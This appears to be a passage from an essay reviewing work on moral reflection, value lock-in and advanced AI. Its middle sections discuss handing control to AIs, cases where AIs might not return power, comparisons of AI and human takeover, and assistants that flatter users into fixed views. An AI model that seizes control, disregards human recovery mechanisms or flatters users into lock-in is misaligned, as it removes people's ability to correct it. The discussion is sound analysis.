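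Values can also drift without being corrected. Over a thousand years, a cruel regime whose values changed at random might become kinder, or it might find new groups to mistreat. Someone who trusts human openness therefore has to believe that reflection or argument would influence how values change.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Advanced AI could give people far more help with reflection than they have ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human and produce arguments that humans might never have thought of. They accept that much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, which AI could help correct, but they doubt that everyone would reach the same conclusions.

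They argue that today's agreement may exist partly because people have not reflected very much. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. People also agree on the value of health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences might then want quite different futures.

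Reflection might also fail to change what people do. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and people may use AI the same way. Even a sound argument may be too unfamiliar to persuade anyone quickly. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by asking readers to imagine explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Wealth might not make people more willing to act on moral arguments either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which would be only about 6% of their income if their $16 trillion of wealth earned a 5% return. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this weak evidence, but it counts against the hope that people would devote most of their resources to doing good once their own needs were met.

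In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes this pessimism about people further, arguing that most would probably ignore AIs that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. AIs built to weigh moral arguments and revise their values might therefore be more open to correction than humans. Bentham's Bulldog approves of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which treats ethics as an ongoing inquiry.

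This proposal challenges the assumption that openness to argument requires human control. It does not show that a misaligned AI would be open to argument, and Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving one control would be extremely bad. The post recommends thorough testing before a handover and, if the handover comes early, a legal process through which humans could take power back. But that process would work only if the AIs respected it, because by then they might run the courts, the economy and the army. Bentham's Bulldog sees no obvious reason why starting with humans in power and possibly handing over to AI later would be less risky than the reverse, and adds that humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

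The comparison also depends on which humans would rule. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson points out that people willing to seize power are probably worse than average, and more likely to be vengeful or sadistic. An AI takeover would also be a bad sign, since it would mean attempts to make the AI cooperative had failed. Davidson leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse, though he worries that future AIs will learn mostly from automated tasks that do little to make them kind. If he is right, the openness argument is much weaker for rule by a dictator than for rule by a large, divided public.

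### AI as a source of arguments and as a filter

Some evidence suggests that AI can already help people think through moral problems. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a benchmark of 1,000 moral cases on which leading models had scored poorly. In the original test, researchers compared the models' answers with scoring guides that people had written. When Zhu and Lazar had the models write scoring guides instead, these came closer to the human guides than the models' answers had. Many of the remaining differences plausibly arose because most moral problems have many sides.

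This shows that models can find many of the considerations people already recognise. It is weaker evidence that they can discover new ones, because a model with a new and correct moral insight might score worse against a human guide. Models have shifted people's moral judgements in experiments, but a model that can persuade people with good arguments may also be able to persuade them with bad ones. Teng and colleagues warn that widespread persuasion by AI could make people's moral views more alike.

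An assistant could also keep people from changing their minds by reflecting their existing values back at them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models what it calls the "trust trap", in which an assistant learns a user's preferences and agrees with her, so she trusts it and uses it more. Her reliance gives the assistant more influence, which holds her to the preferences it first learned.

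A simpler example shows why it matters whether the assistant keeps learning. Suppose a woman's support for some reform is 20 out of 100 when her assistant learns her views, and new arguments would raise it to 80 if she thought the matter through alone. If the assistant never updates and she gives its opinion and her own reflection equal weight, she stays at 50. If she gives the assistant 90% of the weight, she reaches only 26. But an assistant that updated to her latest view every year would only slow her down. With equal weights, she would reach 50, then 65, then 72.5, and continue towards 80.

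The same thing could happen to a whole society. According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. The paper predicts that this loop will make beliefs less diverse and eventually lead people to agree on false ones. It reports real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs, but this evidence is far from showing permanent lock-in. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) predicts that the effect will depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are and how closely people follow their advice. Culturally diverse models, systems that check one another and distrust of AI could weaken the effect.

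### Keeping argument effective without new generations

MacAskill's goal in *Better Futures* is "viatopia", a state from which society can reach a very good future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. He thinks it would probably combine a very low risk of catastrophe with many flourishing moral views, open options and careful decisions. The measures he discusses include preventing autocracy after AGI, making commitments explicitly temporary, and improving collective decision-making. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he cautions that nobody has examined these ideas in depth.

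Temporary commitments would become more important if people stopped dying of old age. Suppose 20% of a population supports a reform. In the earlier example of upbringing, new year-groups raise support past half after 30 years and past two thirds after 47. If nobody dies or is born, support stays at 20% until people change their minds. If arguments win over a net 0.5% of the remaining opponents each year, support takes about 94 years to reach half and 175 years to reach two thirds. A constitution that requires a two-thirds vote for any change would therefore protect old mistakes much longer than it does today. Laws that expired unless a majority renewed them would make such mistakes easier to correct, but could also put good protections at risk.

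Term limits could partly replace death as a way of removing leaders who have stopped listening. They would help less if every candidate had held the same views for centuries, so a society might also need new people. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on raising new minds without pressing them too hard to adopt current morals. Raising them this way would limit what parents and governments could build into the minds they create.

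Argument would also need protection from the systems that enforce the law. If AI police obeyed whoever held office, a leader could cancel the next election. The police would have to obey the constitution instead, including its rules for amendment, and let people criticise both. Citizens would also need AI systems from several independent suppliers, including some systems that challenge their views without being asked.

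Allowing different communities to live by different rules would give people evidence to use in moral arguments. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, disagrees with MacAskill about lock-in but endorses his call for more experiments with policies and institutions. A community that gave digital minds legal rights, for instance, could show others whether their fears about doing so were justified. This would work only if a central authority protected the community from conquest without dictating its values, and if people elsewhere were free to learn how the policy turned out.

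These measures would help those who cannot speak for themselves only if somebody had the job of speaking for them. A legislature could appoint advocates for animals and for digital minds, with the power to force a debate and a vote. The advocates would still have to persuade voters who might gain from ignoring them, as opponents of slavery had to persuade a Parliament that included slave owners.
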